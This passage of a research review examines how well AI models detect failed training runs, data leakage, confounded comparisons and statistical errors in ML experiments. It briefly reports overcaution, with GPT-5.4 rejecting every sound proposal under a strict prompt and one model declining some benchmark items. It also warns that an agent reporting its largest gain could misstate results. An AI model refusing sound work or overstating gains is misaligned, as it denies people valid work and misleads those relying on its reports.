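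The closest evidence comes from another task in the study by Zhao and colleagues, in which models had to match two complete curves to the two sets of settings that produced them. Five of the nine models were right 82% to 86% of the time, and three were at chance. With four options, no model was right more than 34% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Zhao and colleagues think the models compare two candidates rather than judge each one separately. An agent with a failed run usually has many more than two candidate causes. When runs differed in how the optimiser or learning-rate schedule was implemented, every model was at chance until it saw the changed code, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 88%.

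*QCalEval* (2026), which tested models on plots from the calibration of quantum computers, found a similar pattern. Models scored 65% to 91% on describing what was in a plot but only 37% to 75% on diagnosing the calibration. When a fitted curve was unreliable, they called it reliable in 6% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. These scores may not transfer to ML curves, which are more common in the text that models learn from, but they show that describing a curve well is weak evidence of being able to diagnose it.

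### Diagnosis by successive tests

An agent can use the log to form a hypothesis about why training failed and then run an experiment to test it, rather than naming the cause from the log alone. Plumbline, a system that Amazon uses for training language models, works this way. At each stage, an AI agent picks the test that needs the fewest resources among those that could rule out its current hypothesis. It narrows the search from the whole run to one processor and phase of training, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. To confirm the cause, it reruns the failed job with a single change.

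In one case, a training run on eight machines ran out of memory and stopped. The log showed that several processors had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but not which operation needed the memory. The run had worked on short texts, so the agent suspected an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. A test on one machine reproduced the error in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. The agent then found a suspicious operation in the code and derived a formula for its memory use. The formula matched all 16 logged memory requests exactly. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one machine.

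*L4* (2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on another company's platform. According to Wen and colleagues, engineers there had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of cases, and failures that needed escalation took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. Those cases may have been harder than the agent's, so the times don't show how much faster the agent is.

Plumbline found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 50 of the diagnoses located the faulty code. Thirty-two of the problems were silent. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of these, while full training runs were the first to find only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the check for stable training, so they might not have been detectable from loss curves.

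A human reviewer approved the agent's plans, decided what to do when it ran out of hypotheses that a single job could test, and confirmed each problem. Wen and colleagues also count problems by root cause, so a failure that nobody explained might not be among the 61. The count shows that the method can find many real faults, but not how often an agent would succeed alone.

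## Can AI spot data leakage?

Data leakage rarely shows in a training log because it raises scores instead of lowering them. A checker has to look for it in the code, the data or the description of the experiment.

### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. The table applies them to the email classifier from the worked example.

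| Type | How it could happen with the emails |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team reports accuracy on the emails it trained on |
| Preprocessing before the split | The program multiplies rare complaints to balance the classes, then splits the data, so copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection before the split | The team uses all 10,000 labels to pick the words that best predict a complaint |
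| Duplicates | A customer sends the same email twice, and one copy lands in each set |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include a case number that staff assign only to complaints |
| Temporal leakage | The team trains on June's emails and tests on March's, though the program will sort future emails |
| Dependent samples | The same customers appear in both sets, though the claim is about new customers |
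| Sampling bias | The team leaves the emails that staff found hard to label out of the test set |

Tuning on the test set also breaks the separation between training and test data, though this list doesn't include it as a separate type. Sampling bias is leakage only in a broader sense than usual, since the model receives no forbidden information. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates the score in the same way.

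Some of these types can't be detected from the code alone. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. In the code, the drug is just another column, so a checker has to know that doctors prescribe it after the diagnosis. Whether dependent samples count as leakage depends on the claim. If the email program will only serve existing customers, having the same customers in the training and test sets is fine.

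Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Most of the papers come from medicine, biology and other sciences that use machine learning, not from ML research itself. The totals are a lower bound and a poor guide to how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found some. The share of papers with problems ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% (all 17 papers) in one on satellite imaging. *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), a thesis that used language models to search for more such reviews, notes that nobody has robustly measured the prevalence of leakage.

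### A 3% error on pure noise

The standard example of selecting features before splitting the data comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. The example has 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and 5,000 random features that are unrelated to the classes, so any classifier will be wrong on about 50% of new samples.

A researcher uses all 50 labels to choose the 100 features that correlate best with the class. The researcher then estimates the error by cross-validation, splitting the samples into groups and testing on each group after training on the others. The classifier gives each test sample the label of the most similar training sample. The average estimated error is 3%.

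Chance is enough to explain this. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. About 2% of these correlations fall more than 2.33 standard deviations from zero, so roughly 100 of the 5,000 features will have a correlation beyond ±0.33 by chance, and the researcher picks these. Each feature predicts the labels only weakly, but together the 100 separate the classes almost perfectly. They also work on the held-out group, because the researcher used its labels to choose them, but they would predict the labels of new samples no better than chance.

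The correct procedure puts the selection inside the cross-validation:

1. Split the 50 samples into, say, five groups of ten.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Choose the 100 best features using only the other 40 samples, and train the classifier on them.
4. Test it on the ten samples set aside.
5. Do the same for each of the other groups and average the errors.

The estimate is now about 50%, as it should be.

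How far the error is understated depends on the number of features per sample. Stanford University's course page *K-fold cross-validation* gives the same 3% error for 200 people and 20 features chosen from 1,000 random ones. With those numbers, the chosen features' chance correlations with the outcome start at only about 0.16, and the 20 features together would give an error nearer 20%, so the 3% probably comes from the book's version.

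Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give a version with 200 samples, 10,000 random features and a single split. It reports 76% accuracy where the truth is about 50%. The fault is in the order of the steps:

```python
# Wrong: the selector sees the test labels
best = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(features, labels)
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(best, labels)

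# Right: split first, then select on the training set alone
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(features, labels)
selector = SelectKBest(k=25).fit(train_x, train_y)
train_x, test_x = selector.transform(train_x), selector.transform(test_x)
```

Researchers have made this mistake with real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features, where cross-validation gave errors close to zero. The errors were 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that were not used in the selection. In one case, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) could still get an error of zero after scrambling the labels.

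Scrambling the labels is an easy way to test for this leak, because a sound procedure should then do no better than guessing. The test won't reveal duplicates or illegitimate features, because scrambling breaks their link with the labels.

### Which leaks matter?

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and leaky versions of the same procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with two classes to predict. Roth scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

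| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or similar preprocessing before the split | At most 0.005 |
| Stopping the training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by test score | 0.013 |
| Selecting features before the split, with many features per sample | 0.018 |
| Ignoring time order, in data that really changes over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing a model's configuration by test score | 0.040 |
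| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

Duplicates added more than 0.07 in extreme cases, depending on how readily the model memorises single examples. Half the datasets had fewer than about 1,900 rows, and the effects are smaller in larger ones. The gain from picking a lucky seed was gone by 5,000 rows. The results may not carry over to images or text.

A checker that reports every rescaling step before a split could therefore be right every time yet almost never change a conclusion. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman even allow steps that ignore the labels to come before the split. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that exception, but in Roth's data applying it usually makes very little difference.

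A kind of leak that does little harm on average can still change a paper's conclusion, though. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers that reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, a step that Roth puts in the nearly harmless group. Two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. With the leaks removed, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

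### Searching the code and the data

| Method | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it | Preprocessing or selection before the split, training on test data, repeated testing | Duplicates already in the data, illegitimate features, people or dates on the wrong side of the split |
| Duplicate search | Copies and near-copies | Reworded copies, and every leak that involves no copying |
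| Rerunning with a clean split | Whether a leak changes the result, and by how much | Leaks that nobody thought to remove |
| A language model reading the paper | Whatever the description gives away, including splits that ignore people or dates | Whatever the paper leaves out |

The static analysis tool by Yang and colleagues follows each dataset through the code. It marks the steps that combine information from several rows, such as computing an average. If the result reaches the training data and some of those rows later serve as test data, the tool reports leakage.

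Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 94 notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and looked for three kinds of leakage in each. The tool reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, and missed 19 others. Its one false alarm was among 223 cases without a leak, a rate below 0.5%. The person who first labelled the notebooks by hand got seven of 100 wrong. On 107,603 public notebooks, the tool reported leakage in 29.6%. The rate was 33% for student assignments and 16% for tutorials.

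Newer tools build on this approach. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds a language model to generate advice on fixing the leak. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) aims to prevent leaks with software that blocks leaky sequences of steps from running. This could suit AI systems that write and run their own experiments, though it stops only the leaks its rules cover.

Finding duplicates is easy when the checker has both datasets, but companies often keep the training data for large language models secret. Researchers therefore look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has already seen a test. *SrDetection* (2026) found such signs for one set of programming problems and suggests that this approach can reveal leaks that a search for overlapping text would miss. But the evidence is often weak. The method in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) has an average precision of 67% and a recall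 of 65%, so about a third of the leaks it reports are false. Recitation is much better evidence, although a model that doesn't recite a test may still have trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes models that, after seeing a few items from a test, write out other items with their answers.

Simple text searches can also produce many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, searched for answers that the agents might have been able to see, and deliberately set the search to report too much. The search produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read them all and found no real leak. The phrase "ground truth" triggered some of the hits because the agents had used it for their own test cases.

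### Language models as code checkers

*Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) describes a collection of 1,904 code snippets, 6% of which contain leakage. It compares an older GPT model, prompted with and without examples, with CodeBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled code. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that asks a small language model, Qwen3-8B, 66 prepared questions about common mistakes. Samsonau tested the tool on the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled.

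| Detector | Leakage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis by Yang and colleagues | Three kinds together | 68% | 98% |
| Older GPT model, no examples | Three kinds together | 38% | 6% |
| Older GPT model, three examples | Three kinds together | 52% | 19% |
| CodeBERT after training | Three kinds together | 70% | 86% |
| *scicode-lint* | Preprocessing | 100% | 65% |
| *scicode-lint* | Repeated testing | 18% | 80% |
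| *scicode-lint* | Training on test data | 0% | None found |

Without examples, the GPT model's precision was the same as the base rate. It flagged sound code at about the same rate as leaky code, so its flags did not help identify leakage. *scicode-lint* did far better on preprocessing leakage, which usually involves a few lines in the wrong order. To detect repeated testing, a checker has to connect evaluations that may be far apart in the code and work out whether any untouched test data remains.

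*scicode-lint*, which uses the small model Qwen3-8B, was right 97.7% of the time on short test files written to go with its questions. On code from 38 published papers, it reported 21 problems in its most serious category, which includes leakage and some other training bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, found that only 5 of them were real. High scores on planted errors may therefore not carry over to real research code, but results from such a small model give little evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do with the same code.

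### Six models read one paper

There is less evidence on whether language models can spot leakage from a paper alone. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a 2021 paper about a program that lets rescue drones recognise human gestures. Six lab members had performed ten gestures on camera. The 2021 study trained on 90% of the samples, tested on the other 10%, and reported a test accuracy of 99.09%.

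GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 all concluded that the test was leaky, because the same people were probably in both the training and test sets. A program can then do well by learning how the six people in the data move, and may fail with a stranger who needs rescuing. The paper doesn't say that the researchers ignored identity when they split the data, but this is a good inference. Each person would supply about 17% of the samples on average, so a 10% test set is unlikely to contain all of one person's samples and no one else's.

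The models also relied on weaker evidence, such as training and test curves that nearly match. A very easy task would produce the same curves, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly acknowledged.

Only GLM-5 pointed out a second leak. The paper states outright that the researchers kept the version of the program with the highest test accuracy, which is tuning on the test set. GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5 also misstated the size of the dataset as about 9,669 and 8,869 samples, while the counts for the ten gestures add up to 9,869.

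Varga asked the models whether the procedure was free from data leakage and told them where to look, so they didn't have to notice the problem on their own. The test included no sound paper, so a model that reports leakage everywhere would have passed too. Nobody reran the gesture program on new people, so its true accuracy is unknown. The six matching answers are weaker evidence than six independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text. To estimate recall and false alarms, a tester would need many leaky papers mixed with sound ones, and a prompt that doesn't mention leakage. *Tampered ML* supplies sound and flawed versions of experiment plans, not papers, and leakage is among the flaws.

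Some leaks can't be found by reading the paper alone. According to Princeton University's page, this was true of the errors in the four civil war studies. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they argue for each type of leakage that their results are free of it. A language model could check those arguments for gaps, but it would need the code and data to verify the answers.

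## Can AI tell a sound comparison from a confounded one?

Data leakage makes a score too high. But a comparison can mislead even when every score is correct, because something other than the new method may explain the difference.

### How a two-point gain can mislead

In the worked example, the email classifier with a separate subject-line component gets 91% and the baseline gets 89%. The team concludes that the component helps, but any of these problems could undermine that conclusion.

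| Problem | What the team did | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Confound | Switched to newer text-cleaning code when it added the component | Use the same cleaning code for both programs |
| Undertuned baseline | Tried fifty settings for the new program and one for the old | Try equally many settings for each |
| Unequal compute | Trained the new program for twice as long | Give both the same training time |
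| Unequal information | Showed the subject line only to the new program | Paste the subject line above the body for the baseline |
| Mismatched metric | Measured accuracy on all emails, though the claim is about complaints | Report the share of complaints that each program finds |

Unequal tuning alone can produce the whole gain. If the component does nothing and accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of one point, the best of fifty settings will still beat a single setting by about 2.2 points on average. Accuracy can be just as misleading as a metric. If 10% of the emails are complaints, a program that never reports a complaint is 90% accurate, which beats the baseline.

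The unequal information is easy to overlook because it is part of the original experiment. The team did run an ablation, but removing the component also removed the subject line. They didn't test a version that keeps the subject line and drops the separate component. If that version also scores 91%, the subject line is useful and the component isn't.

### Gains that disappeared

Several well-known gains in ML shrank or vanished when other researchers tuned the baseline. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) retuned the LSTM, an older type of network for text, and found that it beat the newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it.

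Optimisers such as Adam provide more recent cases. LAMB's developers reported in 2019 that it beat Adam at training the language model BERT with batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam separately for each phase of training, and Adam then reached a lower loss than LAMB with batches of 32,768 (1.277 compared with 1.342). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and attributed many claimed speed-ups over AdamW, a variant of Adam, to poor tuning. The best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

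A fair comparison of optimisers takes a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that must be right for a strong AdamW baseline, and warns that reusing AdamW's settings can be unfair to a new optimiser. Researchers have little reason to make this effort for a baseline. According to *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), good results with a well-known method earn little credit and are hard to publish. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had much better baselines because improving a known method was the surest way to climb the leaderboard.

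Weak baselines are common in graph machine learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported at least one result significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. One weak result among many baselines may not change a paper's conclusions, so the share of papers with wrong conclusions may be smaller.

Selecting the largest gains makes the problem worse. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), an apparent gain of 9.0 points over stored baseline scores became a loss of 3.9 points when the researchers retrained the baselines. The larger the apparent gain, the more the stored score tended to understate the baseline. An AI agent that runs many experiments and reports the largest gain could easily make the same mistake.

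### Planting one flaw in a sound plan

Ebadian and colleagues built *Tampered ML* to test whether models can recognise flaws like these before anyone runs the experiment. It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment plans, drawn from 981 papers that three leading ML conferences selected for talks or spotlights. One plan in each pair describes the published experiment, and the other is a copy with a planted error.

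Language models make the pairs in four steps:

1. A model extracts a fact sheet from the paper, covering the data, procedure, tuning, metrics and controls. It marks missing details as unspecified instead of guessing them.
2. A model writes the plan from the fact sheet. Other model calls check the sheet against the paper and the plan against the sheet, and a majority must approve each. A further check ensures that the plan makes sense on its own.
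3. A model chooses a flaw and edits the plan to introduce it. The median plan has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or roughly 20 words.
4. Four more checks follow. The edit must depart from what the researchers did in any version of the experiment, and it must change what someone following the plan would do. A reader must be able to detect the flaw without the paper, and the wording mustn't reveal which plan is the altered one.

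The pipeline gave each pair that failed a check one repair or retry, and discarded the pair if it failed again. Finally, Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models had solved.

Confounded comparisons are the largest of the eight flaw categories, with 20.5% of the pairs. Another category covers unfair advantages, such as more tuning or information for one method, and a third covers metrics or baselines that don't match the claim. In a "blocked mechanism", the altered plan removes the situation where the new method could help, as if the team tested its subject-line component on emails without subject lines. Data leakage accounts for only 2.8% of the pairs.

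### Right in one order, wrong in the other

The model is given the research question and both plans, and chooses the more methodologically sound plan. It does this twice, with the plans in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always chooses the first plan scores zero.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs in at least one order. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. When each answer is scored separately, which raises the score for guessing to 50%, the top scores are between 86% and 88%.

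The two ways of scoring give different results because some answers change when the two plans are shown in the opposite order. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders for about 43% of the pairs and in exactly one order for another 47%. When a model was right in only one order, it was often the one with the sound plan first.

In most of these half-right answers, the model found the flaw rather than guessing. Ebadian and colleagues had an LLM judge read the reasoning behind the correct answer in 8,781 such cases from 19 models. The judge found that in 85.5% of them, the model identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered. In nearly all the others, the model pointed to the right part of the plan but gave a different reason. A model can therefore find a flaw when the plans are in one order and accept it when they are in the other. In one pair, a model called it a red flag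 that failed cases were excluded from a win rate, then praised the same exclusion when the plans were swapped.

Even among models that chose the sound plan in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned for longer when it came second. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how a model judges the sound one.

Asking about each pair in both orders at least helps identify unreliable answers. Opus 5's two accuracy figures imply that it gave the same answer in both orders for roughly four-fifths of the pairs, and that over 90% of those answers were right. A laboratory could have a person check the pairs where the answer changed.

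### Why models choose the flawed plan

Some models judge a plan sound because it is specific or discloses its flaws. In one altered plan, image captions leaked information about the answers. One model noticed the leak but still preferred that plan because it was "explicitly disclosed", while the original left its procedure unspecified. Disclosing a leak helps readers judge the result, but the leak can still raise the score.

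Models also treat common practice as evidence that a plan is valid. One favoured an altered plan because it followed the conventions of its field. Using a baseline's default settings is also common practice, but it would make the email comparison unfair. In other cases, models repeated the flawed plan's justification or relied on incorrect recall of the original paper.

The model often detects the flaw but gives it too little weight. It criticises both plans and doesn't identify which problem would invalidate the conclusion. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar weakness.

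Models correct many of these errors when given hints. Ebadian and colleagues took 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had gotten wrong, and told two of the models that one plan in each pair contained a flaw. Both did better, and naming the category of flaw helped even more. Reviewing each plan separately and sorting the concerns by severity also improved the scores, without revealing that anyone had altered a plan.

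### What does 77.9% mean?

A perfect judge would probably score below 100%, because some of the planted flaws aren't real. Ninety-two people with graduate training in ML reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. They judged a pair valid if the flaw was real and made the altered plan clearly worse. Difficult pairs were overrepresented in the sample, so Ebadian and colleagues weighted the results to match the full benchmark and estimate that 86% of its pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

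To work out a ceiling, assume that a perfect judge chooses the original in every valid pair. In the other 14%, assume that it has no reason to prefer either plan, so it picks one at random and keeps to that choice in both orders. Its expected score is

0.86 × 100% + 0.14 × 50% = 93%.

If it guessed again in each order, the ceiling would be 89.5%. The first assumption fits the review results better. Those results and the scores of the three strong models together imply that the models chose the original in both orders for about 42% of the invalid pairs, which would put the ceiling at 92%. The ceiling could also be higher than 93%, because reviewers called many of the rejected pairs ambiguous, and the original may still be slightly better in those.

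Opus 5 scores 15 points below a ceiling of 93%, rather than 22 points below 100%. Under the same assumption, it judges about 82% of valid pairs correctly.

The 86% may be too high, because the reviewers judged whether each pair was valid after seeing the intended answer. Before seeing it, they had chosen the original plan in 59% of the pairs and the altered plan in 35%, and were unsure about the rest. When they had chosen the altered plan, they still called the pair valid 63% of the time. Some had probably missed a real flaw, but others may have deferred to the answer. The 59% can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because the sample over-represented pairs that strong models had failed.

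Removing easy pairs also lowers the models' scores. If the panel had removed 1,000 pairs and Opus 5 could solve 95% of them, its score on the full set would be 84%. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many flawed plans a model would recognise in practice. Comparisons may still be slightly unfair to the models on the panel, because the filter removed pairs they had solved.

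### Judging one plan at a time

A reviewer seldom has a sound version of a plan to compare it with, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each plan on its own, from 0 to 100. On 1,000 pairs, they counted a model as correct when it gave the original plan the higher average rating over three attempts. Opus 5 was again the best model, but it scored only 68.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than when it saw both plans together. Success on a pair in one format was only weakly related to success on it in the other.

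*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can decide if a research plan is good enough to run, which ranking two ratings doesn't require. It uses 1,099 proposals that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading ML conference. The labels come from the conference reviewers' soundness scores, with 641 proposals scored high and 458 scored low. Ho and colleagues dropped proposals with scores in the middle or too much disagreement among reviewers.

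Twelve models judged the proposals under a standard prompt and under a strict prompt that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. In the table, a rejection counts as reporting a flaw.

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% |
| Average of 12 models | Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 64.6% | 25.4% |
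| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 72.2% | 33.6% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.2% of the sound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals, which would be zero for random guessing, went from 18 points to 16. On average, the models rejected more proposals of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a gap that grew from 25 to 39 points.

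Suppose a laboratory uses the average model with the standard prompt to screen 1,000 plans, of which 30% are flawed. The model rejects 78 of the 300 flawed plans and 57 of the 700 sound ones. Screening therefore reduces the share of flawed plans only from 30% to 26% among those it approves.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their scores may reflect problems that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 ML researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. All 12 models are older than Opus 5, so current models may do better.

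The models do notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. More ordinary flaws are harder for the models to catch. One proposal was for a speech system that trains on both sound and video but needs only one of them when it is used. The conference reviewers had criticized its unfair comparisons and missing ablations, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. GPT-5.4 did so despite pointing out that the plan didn't measure efficiency, which was part of the hypothesis.

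A sound plan may still not be worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, to test whether AI can judge which plans are worth running. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

### Noticing a missing experiment

An unfair comparison often looks sound because the problem is a baseline or ablation that the researchers left out. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such gaps. Its benchmark, LimitGen, has 1,000 examples with planted weaknesses and 1,000 with weaknesses that human reviewers described. One way to plant a weakness was to delete every mention of a baseline from a paper. The model was told which aspect of the paper to criticise, such as the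 experimental design, and could name three weaknesses.

On the planted examples, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 52% of the weaknesses, and human experts found 86% in a smaller sample. GPT-4o noticed 41.7% of the missing baselines but only 16.7% of the missing ablations. These two figures seem to come from about a dozen examples each, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern on about 60 of each, noticing 27.0% of the missing baselines and 4.8% of the missing ablations. Giving GPT-4o extracts from related papers raised its score on missing baselines to 66.7%, which makes sense because a reader has to know the rival methods to notice that one is missing.

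Abramovich and Chechik (2025) studied ablations specifically in *AblationBench*, and later tested the newer GPT-5.4. In one task, which uses 83 papers, the model reads a paper up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations. Its score depends on how many of the researchers' own ablations it proposes. In the other, which uses 350 conference submissions, the model reads a full submission and suggests two missing ablations, which LLM judges compare with the reviewers' requests.

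GPT-5.4 had 52% recall and 35% precision on the first task, and 37% recall and 31% precision on the second. The extra suggestions that lowered its precision were rarely good ones that the researchers hadn't thought of. Of 105 suggestions that Abramovich and Chechik examined for the first task, 58 matched the researchers' ablations, and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable.

Ten PhD students did the first task on one paper each. They scored 0.66 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Most of their advantage came from being more selective.

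Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing to change one. The changes they did suggest were often just other settings to try. In the email experiment, the team has already run the easy ablation, which removes the subject-line component. An ablation that keeps the subject text but changes how the program reads it would reveal the unequal information.

### Choosing between plans and criticising one

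| Task | Model | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sounder of two plans, counting each order separately | Claude Opus 5 | 86–88% | 50% |
| Rate two plans separately and give the sound one the higher rating | Claude Opus 5 | 68.8% | 50% |
| Reject an unsound proposal | GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4%, at the same false alarm rate |
| Suggest the missing ablations that reviewers asked for | GPT-5.4 | 37% | Near zero |

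Only the first two rows use the same material and the same model, so they give the cleanest evidence that choosing between two plans is easier than assessing one. A model that sees both plans can focus on the few words that differ, while a model that sees only one has to work out which of about 1,000 words matter. The last task is harder still, because the model has to come up with something that isn't in the text.

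Asking about one type of flaw at a time, such as whether both methods had the same tuning budget, makes criticism more like choosing. The gain from naming the flaw category suggests that this could help. But every pair in *Tampered ML* contains an altered plan, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same question would lead a model to find fault with a sound plan. That problem could be severe, since GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal in *SoundnessBench* when given the strict prompt.

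## Can AI catch conclusions that the statistics do not support?

A fairly designed comparison can still show a false gain, because scores vary by chance and researchers choose which ones to report.

### How noise becomes a finding

Suppose a team compares two copies of the same email classifier, one labelled "new" and the other "baseline". Accuracy averages 89% across seeds, with a standard deviation of one point. The team trains each copy five times, then reports the new method's best run and the baseline's average. The highest of five values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the team can expect a gain of 1.16 points from a method that changes nothing. The new method will score higher about 93% of the time, compared with 50% if the team averaged both.

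For *n* runs with standard deviation σ, the expected false gain is

σ*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. The last factor is the probability that the other *n* − 1 runs all score below *x*.

| Runs of the new method | Expected false gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
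| 100 | 2.51 |

Extra runs normally make a result more reliable, but here they make it worse.

An honest report would average both sets of runs and give a confidence interval. If the team repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true difference. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points, and the interval extends about 1.5 points to either side. The two-point gain in the original email experiment would have an interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. With only one run of each method, two identical programs would differ by at least two points about 16% of the time. These figures cover only the variation between seeds. Every run uses the same 1,000 test emails, so adding seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty from which emails happened to be in the test set.

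Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect to choosing among seeds. If the team averages five runs of each identical program on ten benchmarks and reports only the three most favourable benchmarks, it can expect an average gain of 0.67 points. Choosing the best of many checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from a single run also inflates the score, though usually by less than choosing among separate runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are alike.

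Significance tests don't solve this multiple comparisons problem on their own. When there is no real difference, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 tests. But a reader can apply it only if the team reports how many tests it ran.

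### Evidence from machine learning

Some of the clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where results vary widely between seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms, and the difference had a *p*-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of these splits will look significant by chance. The example shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

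According to Henderson and colleagues, it was also not uncommon for researchers to report only their top few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best seed.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much the number of runs and the choice of summary statistic matter. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, a benchmark on which most published results came from three or five runs. They then drew small sets from the 100 runs to see how much a published score could vary. Several published medians were far too high or too low. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement took 100 runs when using the median, and fewer when using the average of the middle half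 of the scores.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a ranking that depended on how scores were reported. The published scores for a method called CURL came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, and CURL appeared to beat a rival method called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

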